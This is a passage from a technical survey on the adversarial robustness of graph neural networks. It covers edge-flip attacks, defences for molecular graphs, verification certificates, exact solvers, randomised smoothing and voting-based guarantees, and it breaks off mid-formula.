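Attacks on node features can also carry over almost completely from one architecture to another. On Cora-ML, Mafi and colleagues planned feature changes on a GCN and applied them to four other message-passing networks, including GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT). Accuracy fell by 57.4 points on the GCN and by 56.0 to 58.3 points on the others. On Cora and Citeseer, where features only record whether a word is present, the attack kept 21–69% of its effect. The networks differed more on these two datasets in which directions their weights amplify.

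Graph transformers let distant nodes exchange information directly, but they still depend on the edges. Many add features that describe each node's position, such as its shortest distance to other nodes, and one new edge can shorten many of those distances. In *Relaxing Graph Transformers for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Foth, Gosch and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against three graph transformers. They found that these models could be extremely fragile, both when labelling nodes and when classifying whole graphs of shared news stories after the attacker had added nodes.

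Kipf and Welling's design therefore explains only part of the problem. Averaging with S determines which flips do the most damage, and a GCN can't learn to give a node's own features more weight than its neighbours'. But networks without these limitations also fail after a few flips, as do some that go beyond message passing. The more general cause is that they all rely on the edges being correct, and training on clean graphs does not penalise this.

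### Using the defences on whole graphs

Many of these defences assume one large network in which neighbours are similar, and molecules fit neither assumption. If the features record only the element, a carbon and an oxygen share no features, so GCN-Jaccard would delete every bond between them and GNNGuard would ignore those bonds in its first layer. In ethanol, the soft median would treat the oxygen as an outlier and cut its weight at the neighbouring carbon from 0.33 to 0.16, even though the oxygen largely determines the molecule's chemistry.

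Small graphs are another obstacle. Mujkanovic and colleagues had GCN-SVD keep 50 singular values, which would leave any graph with 50 nodes or fewer unchanged, including a typical graph in MUTAG, NCI1 or ENZYMES. Pro-GNN uses training labels to learn its cleaned graph, and a new molecule has no label.

A defence can also act on the readout, which node classifiers don't have. Ennadir and colleagues proposed a readout that builds the graph's vector from the dominant singular vector of the matrix of node vectors. Abbahaddou and colleagues tested GCORN on classifying whole graphs as well as nodes, but they compared it with other defences on feature changes.

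Adversarial training transfers more naturally, since the test graphs are new and memorising the training graphs doesn't help. However, it trains the model to keep the original label on every altered graph. If one of the simulated flips turns ethanol into ethylene oxide, the model learns to classify a mutagen as harmless. The budget would have to exclude such flips, which for molecules requires chemical knowledge.

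### Why researchers turned to proofs

Even adaptive attacks can only show that a defence fails, because one that survives them may still fail against an untried attack. GCN-SVD, for example, seemed sound until someone spent three days working on an attack against it. Abbahaddou and colleagues observe that most defences rely on heuristics and offer no guarantee, which they connect to the growing interest in certificates. A certificate covers every allowed set of flips, including any that a future attack might use.

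## Can one prove that no allowed edge change alters a given GCN's label?

Such proofs exist for many small graphs, but most cover networks simpler than Kipf and Welling's or built differently. In 2020, Jin and colleagues published the first certificate for GCNs that label whole graphs. It takes seconds to run for budgets of up to 20 edge flips, but it only works for a network with one convolution.

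### Certified, vulnerable or undecided

Computing the lowest margin within the budget usually takes too long, so researchers bound it from below and above. A positive lower bound certifies the label. If an attack finds an altered graph with a negative margin, the label is vulnerable. If the lower bound is negative and the lowest margin the attack finds is positive, the case is undecided, because either the bound is too loose or the attack is too weak.

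A verification method is sound if every label it certifies is safe. It is complete if it also certifies every safe label, given enough time. Jin and colleagues' method is sound but incomplete.

For very small budgets, trying every perturbation is a sound and complete method, and it works for any classifier, including Kipf and Welling's network. A molecule with 17 atoms, the median for MUTAG, has 136 pairs of atoms. Checking all single edge flips takes 136 runs of the classifier, all sets of two flips another 9,180, and all sets of three another 410,040. More sophisticated methods are useful for larger graphs and budgets.

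A certificate against poisoning has to cover every network that training might have produced. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* does this for node classification, and its certificate against altered labels scales to ogbn-arxiv. The certificates below all assume fixed trained weights.

### Splitting the margin into one term per node

In the one-convolution network that Jin and colleagues analysed, with a mean readout over n nodes, the margin against a rival class c is a sum with one term per node:

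margin = Σ f_v, where f_v = (1/n) σ(P_v X W) (U_y − U_c).

Here P_v is node v's row of P, σ is the activation function, and U_y and U_c are the output weights for the correct class and the rival class.

The split works because P takes a plain average. Row v of P depends only on which neighbours v has, so changing another node's row does not affect f_v. In S, the weight of each neighbour also depends on that neighbour's degree, so the terms no longer separate. Jin and colleagues chose P for simplicity and reported that it performs about as well as S, but a certificate for a network that uses P does not apply to one that uses S. The split also works for attention weights that depend only on the node features, but not for a maximum readout.

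The nodes still share one global budget. The method deals with this in two stages:

1. For each node v and each number of changes j within its local budget, find a_v(j), the lowest value that f_v can take after j changes to v's row of A.
2. Go through the nodes in order and work out T_v(j), the lowest total for the first v nodes after j changes:

T_v(j) = min over k of [T_(v−1)(j − k) + a_v(k)].

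The second stage uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. It finds the best way to divide the budget without listing every division.

The first stage is quick if the network has no ReLU. Fixing how many neighbours a node loses and gains also fixes its new degree. Sorting then finds the worst change, which drops the neighbours that help the correct class most and adds the nodes that help it least. With a ReLU, the simplest approach is to try every combination. A graph with 32 nodes has 4,495 ways to change three entries in one row.

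A version of the earlier four-node graph, with edges 1–2 and 3–4 and features 1, 1, −1 and −1, shows the calculation. Suppose the network has one convolution with P and a ReLU, and the label is A if the mean readout exceeds 0.3. The lowest contributions to the readout are:

| Changes to the node's row | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 or node 2 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Node 3 or node 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

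Flipping one edge changes two rows, so a budget of one flip allows two row changes. Dynamic programming assigns one change to node 1 and one to node 2, which gives a readout of 0.167. That is below 0.3, so the method can't certify the label. But the lowest readout any single flip can actually produce is 0.333, by joining a positive node to a negative node.

### Putting a price on one-way edges

The bound of 0.167 is too low because it allows one-way edges. Row 1 gains node 3, but row 3 doesn't gain node 1. Jin and colleagues corrected for this with a Lagrange dual, which adds a price for breaking a rule instead of enforcing the rule directly. For every pair of nodes they added

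λ_uv (A_uv − A_vu)

to the margin. In a symmetric matrix the two entries are equal and the term is zero, so the price never affects a genuine undirected graph. The minimum over all matrices, one-way edges included, is therefore a valid lower bound whatever the prices are. The method looks for the prices that make this bound as high as possible. Each price applies to single entries of A, so dynamic programming still works.

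In the example, suppose the method adds 1/12 to the value being minimized whenever the row of a positive node gains a negative node, and subtracts 1/12 whenever the row of a negative node gains a positive one. The earlier solution now has a value of 0.167 + 2/12 = 0.333. Making two changes of the second kind gives 0.5 − 2/12, which is also 0.333. No other pair of changes gives a lower value, so the readout stays above 0.3 and no single flip can change the label. Here the bound equals the true minimum, but in general it can be lower.

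### Handling the ReLU

Trying every combination of neighbours becomes slow as the local budget grows. For networks with a ReLU, Jin and colleagues therefore replaced the problem with a convex one, in which any local minimum is also the global minimum. They made two changes:

- Entries of A can take any value between 0 and 1, as if a graph could contain half an edge.
- The margin gives way to a convex envelope, the highest convex function that is nowhere above the function it replaces.

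Both changes can only lower the minimum, so a positive result still proves that the label is safe.

Before taking the envelope, they also had to simplify the ReLU. Suppose a hidden unit's input x always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. If the unit's output favours the correct class, the ReLU can stay as it is. If it favours the rival, the method replaces the ReLU with the straight line

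u (x − l) / (u − l),

which meets the ReLU at both ends and lies above it in between. With l = −1 and u = 1, the line gives 0.5 at x = 0, where the ReLU gives 0. The bound then credits the rival with more than the network ever would. Jin and colleagues attributed the gap between their bound and their attack to this approximation.

The algorithm for solving the convex problem must repeatedly find the best matrix for a simplified, linear objective. This step is NP-hard when both budgets and symmetry apply, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time. Slightly enlarging the set of allowed matrices makes the step easy and keeps the certificate valid.

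### An attack to test the bound

To find out how loose the bound was, Jin and colleagues built an attack with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps two copies of the adjacency matrix. The first has to respect the budgets and the second has to be symmetric. The attack repeatedly does the following:

1. Use dynamic programming to find the first copy that gives the lowest margin, with a penalty for differing from the second.
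2. Update the second copy with a formula that brings it close to the first.
3. Adjust the penalty to push the two copies together.

The attack then tries to improve the result by removing, adding or swapping individual edges. ADMM isn't guaranteed to find the worst graph, but any allowed graph it finds with a negative margin proves that allowed edge changes can alter the label. On ENZYMES, the attack lowered accuracy more than Dai and colleagues' attack did.

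### Results on ENZYMES

Jin and colleagues trained on 30% of the 600 enzymes, used 20% to choose settings and tested on the remaining half. The network had one hidden layer of 32 units and a mean readout. The global budget ranged from 1 to 20 flips. Almost no graphs were undecided without a ReLU, and fewer than 20% were undecided with one.

Those figures are for networks with robust training, which adds a penalty to the loss for each rival class c:

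max(0, 1 + the largest value of z_c − z_y over the allowed perturbations).

The penalty used in robust training is zero once the worst-case margin is at least 1. Robust training significantly increased the share of certified graphs and reduced the damage from the ADMM attack. Jin and colleagues chose settings that didn't reduce test accuracy.

The certificate took these average times per graph and rival class, with a budget of 20 flips:

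| Dataset | Median nodes | Without ReLU | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 32 | 0.37 seconds | 1 second |
| D&D | 284 | 7.3 seconds | 28 seconds |

A full certificate for an enzyme must rule out five rival classes, which takes about two seconds without a ReLU and about five seconds with one. The time grows somewhat more slowly than the square of the number of nodes.

The local budgets make these guarantees narrower than "20 flips" suggests. At attack strength 3, only about 60% of the nodes in each graph could gain or lose an edge. The rest had a budget of zero because their degrees were too far below the highest in the graph. Low-degree nodes' averages move most after a flip, so the certificate leaves out some of the changes that would affect individual nodes most. The local budgets can also stop the attacker from using the whole global budget. If 18 nodes may each change one edge,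 the attacker can make at most nine flips.

### A certified label can be wrong

The certified ENZYMES classifiers were inaccurate even before an attack, labelling fewer than 40% of the test graphs correctly, compared with 17% for random guessing. Errica and colleagues' baseline, which ignores edges, reached 65%, although it had more training data.

For small budgets, the certified share was well above the accuracy. A graph that the network already gets wrong can't have a positive margin for its true label, so the certified share can't be the fraction of all test graphs with such a margin. It must either cover only correctly labelled graphs or measure whether the predicted label stays the same, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues didn't specify which.

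If a classifier labels 35% of graphs correctly and 90% of those are certified, only about 32% of all graphs are both correct and certified. This combined figure, often called certified accuracy, is more useful than the 90% to anyone who wants to use the classifier.

A very high certified share can also be a warning sign. On PROTEINS, Jin and colleagues certified every graph for an ordinarily trained network without a ReLU, at every budget they tried. A network whose label never changes after 20 flips probably makes little use of the edges. On MUTAG, a similar network had an accuracy of 65.3% in all ten runs. About two thirds of the molecules in MUTAG are in one class, so the network may have given every molecule the same label.

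### More than one convolution

With two convolutions, the margin no longer splits into independent terms for each node. The second convolution averages vectors that the first has already mixed, so changing one row of P also affects other nodes' terms.

Jin and colleagues outlined an extension for a network without a ReLU, where the margin is a quadratic function of P. If P₀ is the matrix for the original graph, they bounded the margin from below by

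margin at P₀ + (a linear function of P − P₀) − (κ/2) ‖P − P₀‖²,

where κ is a limit on how strongly the function can curve. The first two parts split by node. So does the last, because the squared entries in a row of P add up to 1/(d_v + 1). The one-convolution method then applies. For a ReLU between the convolutions, they first replace it with straight-line bounds.

They reported no experiments with this extension, and the certificate they did test does not cover the standard two-layer design. The extension is probably looser, because κ applies the worst-case curvature in every direction. It is also computationally demanding, because the curvature matrix has a row and a column for every entry of P, or about 6.5 billion entries for a graph with 284 nodes.

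Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, used a different method that covers several convolutions. They represented all the possible inputs as one set and passed it through the network to get the set of possible outputs. If every output in that set gives the same class, no allowed change alters the label.

It is difficult to keep track of which values can occur together. If one uncertain edge affects two nodes, the output set shouldn't combine the first node's value with the edge and the second node's value without it. Ladner and colleagues used polynomial zonotopes, which preserve these dependencies by writing every value as a polynomial in a shared list of unknowns. The computing time is polynomial in the number of uncertain edges and features, whereas the number of graphs to check doubles with each uncertain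 edge. On three datasets, the output sets were tight, and the method soon became faster than checking every graph as the number of uncertain edges grew. It is still incomplete, because the sets can include outputs that no allowed graph produces.

### When different flips give the same graph

An edge budget counts flips even when they leave the graph the same, like the two that only swap ethanol's carbons. Jin, Yu and Zhang therefore added a limit on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the original graph and the altered one. Let C_ij be the distance between nodes i and j inside one graph, and D_ij the same for the other. In its simplest form, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is

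min over matchings π of (1/n²) Σ (C_ij − D_π(i)π(j))²,

where π pairs each node of the first graph with a node of the second. If the two graphs differ only in how their nodes are numbered, some matching makes every term zero.

For distances inside a graph, they used the resistance distance, which treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor. In ethanol, neighbouring atoms are at distance 1 and the two ends at distance 2. Closing the chain into a ring puts every pair at distance 2/3. The results for ethanol are:

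| Change | Flips | Gromov–Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two carbons | 2 | 0 |
| Turn it into dimethyl ether | 2 | 0 |
| Close the chain into a ring | 1 | 0.44 |

The second row shows a weakness of this distance, which compares only the structures, not the elements. It correctly ignores the swapped carbons, but because dimethyl ether is also a chain of three atoms, it ignores a real change of molecule too. The edge budgets still apply, so the attacker can't make unlimited changes of this kind.

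Jin, Yu and Zhang couldn't compute the distance exactly for larger graphs because finding the best matching is too hard. They replaced the matchings with a wider family of matrices and derived a convex lower bound. Since this bound can only underestimate the distance, their certificate covers every graph within the stated limit and possibly some beyond it. They chose resistance over shortest-path length because a formula gives all the resistances at once and can be bounded in a similar way.

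On MUTAG, the certificate left fewer than 20% of the molecules undecided for a GCN with one convolution, no ReLU and a mean readout. Each atom could gain or lose at most one bond, with a global budget of up to ten flips. The certificate does not cover deletions that split a molecule, because the distance between disconnected atoms is infinite. This rules out deleting any one bond on its own in a molecule without rings.

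### Exact methods

An exact verifier is sound and complete, so with enough time it either certifies the label or finds an attack. By contrast, most certificates based on random noise hold only with high probability.

Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, wrote the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Each possible edge gets a variable A_uv that is 0 or 1. A node's value x_u reaches a neighbour only if the edge exists, so the program needs the product p = A_uv x_u, which isn't linear. If x_u lies between l and h, four linear inequalities have the same effect:

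l A_uv ≤ p ≤ h A_uv

x_u − h (1 − A_uv) ≤ p ≤ x_u − l (1 − A_uv).

The first line forces p to be 0 when A_uv is 0, and the second forces p to equal x_u when A_uv is 1. Each ReLU gets a similar set of inequalities and its own 0/1 variable.

A standard solver then uses branch and bound:

1. Let the 0/1 variables take fractional values and compute a lower bound on the margin.
2. If the bound is positive, this branch contains no attack.
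3. If the solver finds a solution in whole numbers with a negative margin, it has found an attack and stops.
4. Otherwise, choose a variable, create one branch where it is 0 and one where it is 1, and repeat for each.

The search is much faster if the bounds l and h are close together. Suppose a node has five neighbours, each of which contributes between 1 and 2 to a sum, and the attacker may delete two edges. If the solver ignores this budget, it must allow for losing all five neighbours, so the lower bound is 0. With the budget included, at least three neighbours must remain, which raises the lower bound to 3. Hojny and colleagues calculated such bounds from the graph and the budgets before the search. In a second version, they also updated the bounds on each branch as the solver fixed more edges.

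They tested networks with three GraphSAGE layers that add up the neighbours' vectors. The readout was also a sum. They allowed both additions and deletions, up to 10% of the number of edges, and gave each problem two hours. The figures below are for local attack strength 2, with the tightened bounds and Gurobi, a commercial solver:

| Dataset | Average nodes | Problems compared | Solved | Certified | Average time |
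|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 33 | 5,915 | 5,895 | 3,548 | 75 seconds |
| MUTAG | 18 | 1,589 | 1,589 | 44 | 60 seconds |

With SCIP, an open-source solver, the tightened bounds made the search about three times as fast. With Gurobi, the same bounds slowed the search on MUTAG, where most labels were vulnerable and could be settled by finding an attack, which doesn't require good bounds.

The word "exact" needs two qualifications here. First, each problem compared the predicted class with only one rival. That is enough for MUTAG's two classes, but an allowed edge change may still switch an enzyme certified against one rival to one of the other four classes. Second, computers round numbers, and the solvers sometimes disagreed about whether a label was safe. The comparison leaves out these cases, 85 of 6,000 problems on ENZYMES and 291 of 1,880 on MUTAG.

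GNNev, the tool introduced in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, adds constraints one layer at a time, so only labels that are hard to certify need the constraints for every layer. It starts with the last layer and lets the values entering that layer vary freely within their bounds. If no attack is possible even then, the label is safe. Otherwise, GNNev adds the constraints for the layer before and checks again. It also handles networks that combine neighbours by mean or maximum, and it can check all rival classes at once.

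The comparison with Hojny and colleagues' method used networks with sums, allowed only edge deletions and again covered one rival class, with a time limit of five minutes per graph. MUTAG has 188 graphs and ENZYMES has 600.

| Deletions allowed | MUTAG: solved | MUTAG: certified | ENZYMES: solved | ENZYMES: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 6 | 600 | 582 |
| 2 | 185 | 6 | 495 | 399 |
| 5 | 148 | 4 | 152 | 43 |
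| 10 | 136 | 0 | 210 | 9 |
| 50 | 136 | 0 | 544 | 2 |

The ENZYMES problems were hardest with budgets of five and ten deletions. With one deletion there are few graphs to consider, and with 50 an attack is easy to find. With five deletions allowed, Hojny and colleagues' method solved only 35 of the 600 problems in the same time.

In the GNNev experiment, deleting one edge can change the label of 182 of the 188 MUTAG molecules, although the network was 89% accurate on a small test set. Jin, Yu and Zhang certified most MUTAG molecules against larger budgets, but they used one convolution with averages, trained for robustness and excluded deletions that split the molecule. The GNNev experiment used three layers with sums and allowed every deletion, including ones that leave no valid molecule. A certificate applies only to one trained network and one set of allowed changes, so neither result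 measures the robustness of GNNs on MUTAG in general.

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents RobLight, which does not use a general-purpose solver. RobLight treats as unknown every edge that the attacker may flip, then runs two fast checks. The first restores all the unknown edges to their original state and computes the label. If the label differs from the original, RobLight has found an attack. The second computes bounds on the class scores that hold for every way of filling in the unknown edges. If the bounds show that the original class always scores highest, no way of filling them in changes the label. If neither check gives an answer, RobLight picks one unknown edge and repeats the checks with that edge present and with it absent.

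After fixing an edge, the program recalculates only the nodes that the edge can affect. It also multiplies each neighbour's vector by the weights before adding them, which gives tighter bounds. In the worst case, the number of branches still doubles with every unknown edge. GNNev's developers acknowledge that RobLight outperforms their tool, but point out that RobLight can't verify changes to node features or produce a proof that another program could check.

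These exact tools apply to networks that combine neighbours by sum, mean or maximum, with the same rule at every node. Kipf and Welling's network uses the weighted average S instead, so the exact results are only indirect evidence about it.

### Limits in principle

Faster solvers won't remove the difficulty altogether, because deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete even for one fixed GNN, as Lu and colleagues proved. Checking a proposed attack is easy, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out takes exponential time in the worst case. Individual graphs can still be easy, as the tables show.

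*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that it is undecidable whether a message-passing graph classifier satisfies a guarantee that covers graphs of every size, such as "no graph that meets these conditions ever gets this label". This means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every such classifier and every such guarantee.

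Their proof uses Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of word pairs, such as (a, ab) and (bb, b), the task is to decide whether some sequence of pairs spells the same text in the first words as in the second. Taking these two pairs in order works, because a + bb and ab + b both spell "abb". No algorithm can solve every such puzzle, since there is no limit on how long the shortest solution might be.

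Sälzer and Lange represented a proposed solution as a graph, with a chain of nodes for each of the two texts and edges that mark where the words begin. They then built a network that outputs 0 exactly when the graph encodes a correct solution. An algorithm that could determine whether any graph makes this network output 0 would also solve the puzzle, which no algorithm can do.

The proof needs graphs of unlimited size, because solutions can be arbitrarily long. A certificate for one molecule or protein concerns a fixed set of nodes and a limited number of flips, so there are only finitely many graphs to check. A graph with 32 nodes has about 2 × 10^149 possible sets of edges, far too many to try in practice, but an algorithm that tried them all would eventually reach the right answer. Sälzer and Lange make the same point about earlier certificates for graph classifiers, including Jin and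 colleagues'. Sälzer and Lange's theorem also concerns networks that add up neighbours' vectors and process the sums with small neural networks, so it doesn't settle the question for a GCN, which takes averages and is less expressive.

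## What can be guaranteed by voting over altered copies of a graph?

A vote over altered copies of a graph can guarantee that the winning label will not change under a stated number of edge flips. This works with any network used to label the copies, whereas relaxations and exact solvers need a separate analysis for each architecture. However, the guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the same network used on its own.

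### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing comes from image classification, where it adds random noise to the pixels. On a graph, the noise flips edges:

1. Make a copy of the graph and flip each pair of nodes with probability p.
2. Classify the copy with an ordinary network, called the base classifier.
3. Repeat many times and return the most common label.

The first two steps have a random result, so each label has some probability of coming out. The smoothed classifier is defined as the label with the highest probability:

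g(A) = the class c with the highest Pr(f(A ⊕ N, X) = c),

where f is the base classifier, N is a random symmetric 0/1 matrix, and ⊕ flips the pairs where N has a 1.

Suppose that p = 0.3 and an attacker flips one pair, u–v. This pair keeps its original state in 70% of the copies of the original graph, but in only 30% of the copies of the altered graph. The noise on all other pairs is the same for both graphs, so a given copy is at most 7/3 times as likely to come from one graph as from the other.

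This limits how many votes the attacker can change. Suppose that 90% of the original graph's copies get the correct label. In the worst case, these include every copy in which u–v is the same as in the original graph. Such copies make up 70% of the total for the original graph but only 30% for the altered one. The remaining correctly labeled copies increase by a factor of 7/3, from 20% of the total to about 47%. The correct label therefore gets at least about 77% of the altered graph's votes, so no single flip can change the outcome.

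With k flips, the copies fall into k + 1 groups according to the number q of flipped pairs on which they match the altered graph. A copy with a given q is

((1 − p)/p)^(k − 2q)

times as likely to come from the original graph as from the altered one. To find the worst case, assign the correct votes to the copies with the highest ratio first, then add up the probabilities of those copies under the altered graph. If the total exceeds one half, the label is safe. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other assignment gives a lower total.

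With p = 0.3, the correct label needs more than these shares of the original vote:

| Flips to certify | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share needed (%) | 78.6 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 97.1 | 99.3 |

More noise lowers the majority needed to certify a given number of flips. Certifying one flip takes 94.4% of the vote with p = 0.1 but only 66.7% with p = 0.4. However, noisier copies look less like the original graph, so they are harder for the base classifier to label.

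### Why the guarantee is only probable

Nobody can count the whole vote, because even a molecule with 17 atoms has about 10^41 possible altered copies. Researchers therefore classify a random sample of the copies and compute a lower confidence bound on the winning class's true share of the vote.

If 950 out of 1,000 copies get the correct label, the lower bound on the true share is about 92.5% at 99.9% confidence. That bound certifies three flips, although a true share of 95% would certify four. There is a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high because the sample was unrepresentative. Someone who certifies 1,000 graphs this way should expect at most about one such error.

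The sample size also limits the certificate. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the bound is only 99.31%, which certifies nine flips with p = 0.3. With 30 copies that all agree, the bound is 79.4%, which certifies one flip.

### Results with equal noise on every pair

In *Certified Robustness of Graph Classification against Topology Attack with Randomized Smoothing*, Gao, Hu and Gong (2020) ran the test closest to the standard design. They smoothed a two-layer GCN that sorts graphs into eight types, including cycles, stars, wheels and grids. They trained on 320 synthetic graphs, tested on 160, and classified between 1,000 and 10,000 copies of each test graph. More noise raised the largest number of flips they could certify but lowered accuracy. Classifying more copies also raised that number, but made little difference to certificates for a few flips.

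The experiments tested budgets of up to 16 flips, which can be too many for this task. A star with ten outer nodes becomes a wheel when ten added edges join those nodes in a ring. Certifying the star's correct label against ten flips would therefore guarantee that the classifier also labels the wheel a star.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, proved that no larger certificate is possible with this noise unless one knows something about the base classifier. They tested a GCN on the papers in Cora and GIN on the molecules in MUTAG. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

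| Flips | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (nodes, GCN) | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| MUTAG (graphs, GIN) | 45 | 45 | 40 |

Smoothing did no better in these tests than ignoring the graph, though the data splits may differ. On MUTAG, always predicting the more common label would give about 66% accuracy, however many edges were flipped. On Cora, Kipf and Welling's network without edges scored 55.1%, and flipping edges could not lower that score.

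### Noise that respects the structure of the graph

Part of the problem is that flipping each possible edge with the same probability mostly adds edges, because real graphs have far more missing edges than existing ones. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, calculated that even a flip probability of 0.01 would give each paper in the citation network Cora-ML about 28 random neighbours, while the average paper has six real ones.

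They therefore used two probabilities, p₊ for adding a missing edge and p₋ for deleting an existing one. Their certificate counts additions and deletions separately and works for any GNN, including whole-graph classifiers. It is also fast to compute because the number of groups of copies depends only on the number of flips, not on the size of the graph.

For example, suppose that a molecule has 17 atoms and 20 bonds. Equal noise with p = 0.3 adds about 35 bonds and deletes six, which leaves little of the original structure. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, the noise adds about one bond and deletes 12. The same reasoning as before gives the share of the vote needed to certify each kind of flip:

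| Flips to certify | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions (%) | 82.5 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Deletions (%) | 69.7 | 81.6 | 88.9 |

A 90% majority guarantees that the predicted label will withstand three deletions but only one addition. The weaker protection against additions is a drawback, at least for citation networks, where Chen and colleagues found that additions can change far more labels than deletions.

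In 2023, Osselin and colleagues also proposed varying the probabilities between regions of a graph. This works because the calculation uses only the noise on the flipped pairs. In a protein, one could add noise only to pairs whose measured distance is doubtful and leave the rest of the structure intact. However, pairs without noise get no guarantee. If the attacker flips such a pair, every copy of the altered graph differs from every copy of the original, so the original vote gives no information about the new one.

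Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, used noise that only deletes edges. In some copies, the noise deletes every edge an attacker added, leaving an ordinary copy of the original graph. If it deletes each edge with probability 0.9, all of k added edges disappear with probability 0.9^k. For six edges that is 53%, so a near-unanimous vote keeps its result, but for seven it is 48% and the guarantee fails. Lin and colleagues applied the idea to networks that learn from unlabelled graphs. These networks had a certified accuracy of 44% on the papers in ogbn-arxiv against up to ten added edges.

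### Voting without randomness

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *GNNCert*, replaced random copies with a fixed division of the edges, which makes the guarantee certain:

1. Assign every pair of nodes to one of T groups by applying a hash function to the two nodes' ID numbers. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
2. Build T subgraphs. Each keeps all the nodes and features, but only the edges in its own group.
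3. Classify each subgraph and take the majority label.

A pair's group depends only on the two ID numbers and not on which edges exist. Flipping one edge therefore changes one subgraph and at most one vote. After M flips, the winning class has lost at most M votes and its rival has gained at most M, so the label is safe if

n_y − M > n_c + M,

where n_y and n_c are the original vote counts for the winner and the rival.

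For example, suppose the vote is 22 to 8. After six flips it is at worst 16 to 14, and after seven it could be tied at 15. If a tie counts as a failure, this vote certifies at most six flips.

In GNNCert, the class with the lower number wins ties, so a winner with the lower number is safe against a seventh flip. The formula in Xia and colleagues' theorem gives seven whichever class has the lower number, which is one too many when the rival has it. The inequality in their proof gives the correct answer.

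In the four-node example, the vote can still give A even though adding edge 2–3 changes the GCN's label for the whole graph to B. Suppose there are three groups, with edge 1–2 in one, edge 3–4 in another and none in the third. The readout is 0.5 for all three subgraphs, above the threshold of 0.4, so the vote is 3 to 0 for A. If edge 2–3 is added to the empty group, that subgraph's readout drops to 0.25 and its vote changes to B, but A still wins by 2 to 1.

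Dividing the edges also has the drawback that some subgraphs of a small graph may have no edges. Xia and colleagues used 30 groups by default, so a molecule with 20 bonds produces at least ten subgraphs without bonds. The base classifier can label those only by their atoms, so part of the robustness comes from using the edges less.

Unlike with message passing, the method's output can also depend on how the atoms are numbered. Renumbering them moves bonds to different groups, which could change the label of the same molecule. The certificate assumes that the ID numbers stay fixed.

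### How the two kinds of vote compare

Xia and colleagues tested GNNCert on eight datasets, mainly with GIN as the base classifier. In most cases it had higher certified accuracy than three methods based on random copies, including those of Wang and colleagues and Bojchevski and colleagues. It also worked with a GCN as the base classifier. Training the base classifier on subgraphs instead of whole graphs improved the results, as did using more groups.

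On MUTAG, GNNCert had a certified accuracy of 92% against any single addition or deletion, well above the 66% accuracy of always giving the more common label. In the GNNev experiment, deleting one bond could change the label given to nearly every molecule.

Results for larger changes on MUTAG are less convincing. Certified accuracy was 59% when an attacker could add or delete one atom with any number of bonds. Xia and colleagues also report 54% against five flips when the number of groups is 0.3 times the number of atoms. That figure can't be right as described, because a molecule with 17 atoms would have only five groups, and five votes can certify a prediction against at most two flips.

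The comparison with methods that use random copies was not entirely even. Those methods used 1,000 copies, and the ones that flip pairs used p = 0.3, so they could certify at most nine flips. With 30 groups, GNNCert can certify 14 even if ties count as failures. Xia and colleagues also set both p₊ and p₋ to 0.3 for Bojchevski and colleagues' method, which removes its main advantage. That method's base classifier was 68% accurate on MUTAG, hardly better than always guessing the larger class. Wang and colleagues' base classifier reached 89% with what should have been the same noise, so something else in the set-up must have differed.

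Later work has extended both approaches. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) presented a voting scheme that covers changes to edges, nodes and features, for both node and graph classification. *AGNNCert* incorrectly describes GNNCert as limited to changes in either edges or features. GNNCert has a version that divides both and certifies them together, although one edge flip can then change many votes.

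Another scheme, from *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025), adds a second vote to decide which edges best explain the label. AuditVotes, a 2026 defence for GNNs cited in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), combines smoothing with graph augmentation.

### Guarantees against altered training data

Voting can also protect against poisoning if each voter is a separate network trained on a separate part of the data. Changing one training item then affects only one network, so it changes at most one vote.

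For whole graphs, *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* proposes PGNNCert, which uses a hash function to divide the edges of every training graph into the same number of groups. One network trains on the first group from every graph, another on the second, and so on. PGNNCert divides a new graph in the same way, and each network votes on its label using one part. Flipping an edge in any training graph affects only one network, so the margin of the vote determines how many flips across the whole training set the prediction is guaranteed to withstand.

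The other certificates concern altered labels or single nodes. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, improved how certificates are calculated from votes when an attacker changes training labels. The usual calculation assumes that one changed label can change any network's vote. If ten networks vote 7 to 3, two changed votes could produce a tie, so the usual certificate covers only one changed label. But if changing any one network's vote takes 20 changed labels, a tie takes 40, and the certificate covers 39.

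To find out how many labels it takes, they used networks of infinite width, whose training is equivalent to a simpler method that mathematicians can analyse exactly. With two classes and strong enough regularisation, the label of a test image depends on the sign of

Σ y_i Q_i,

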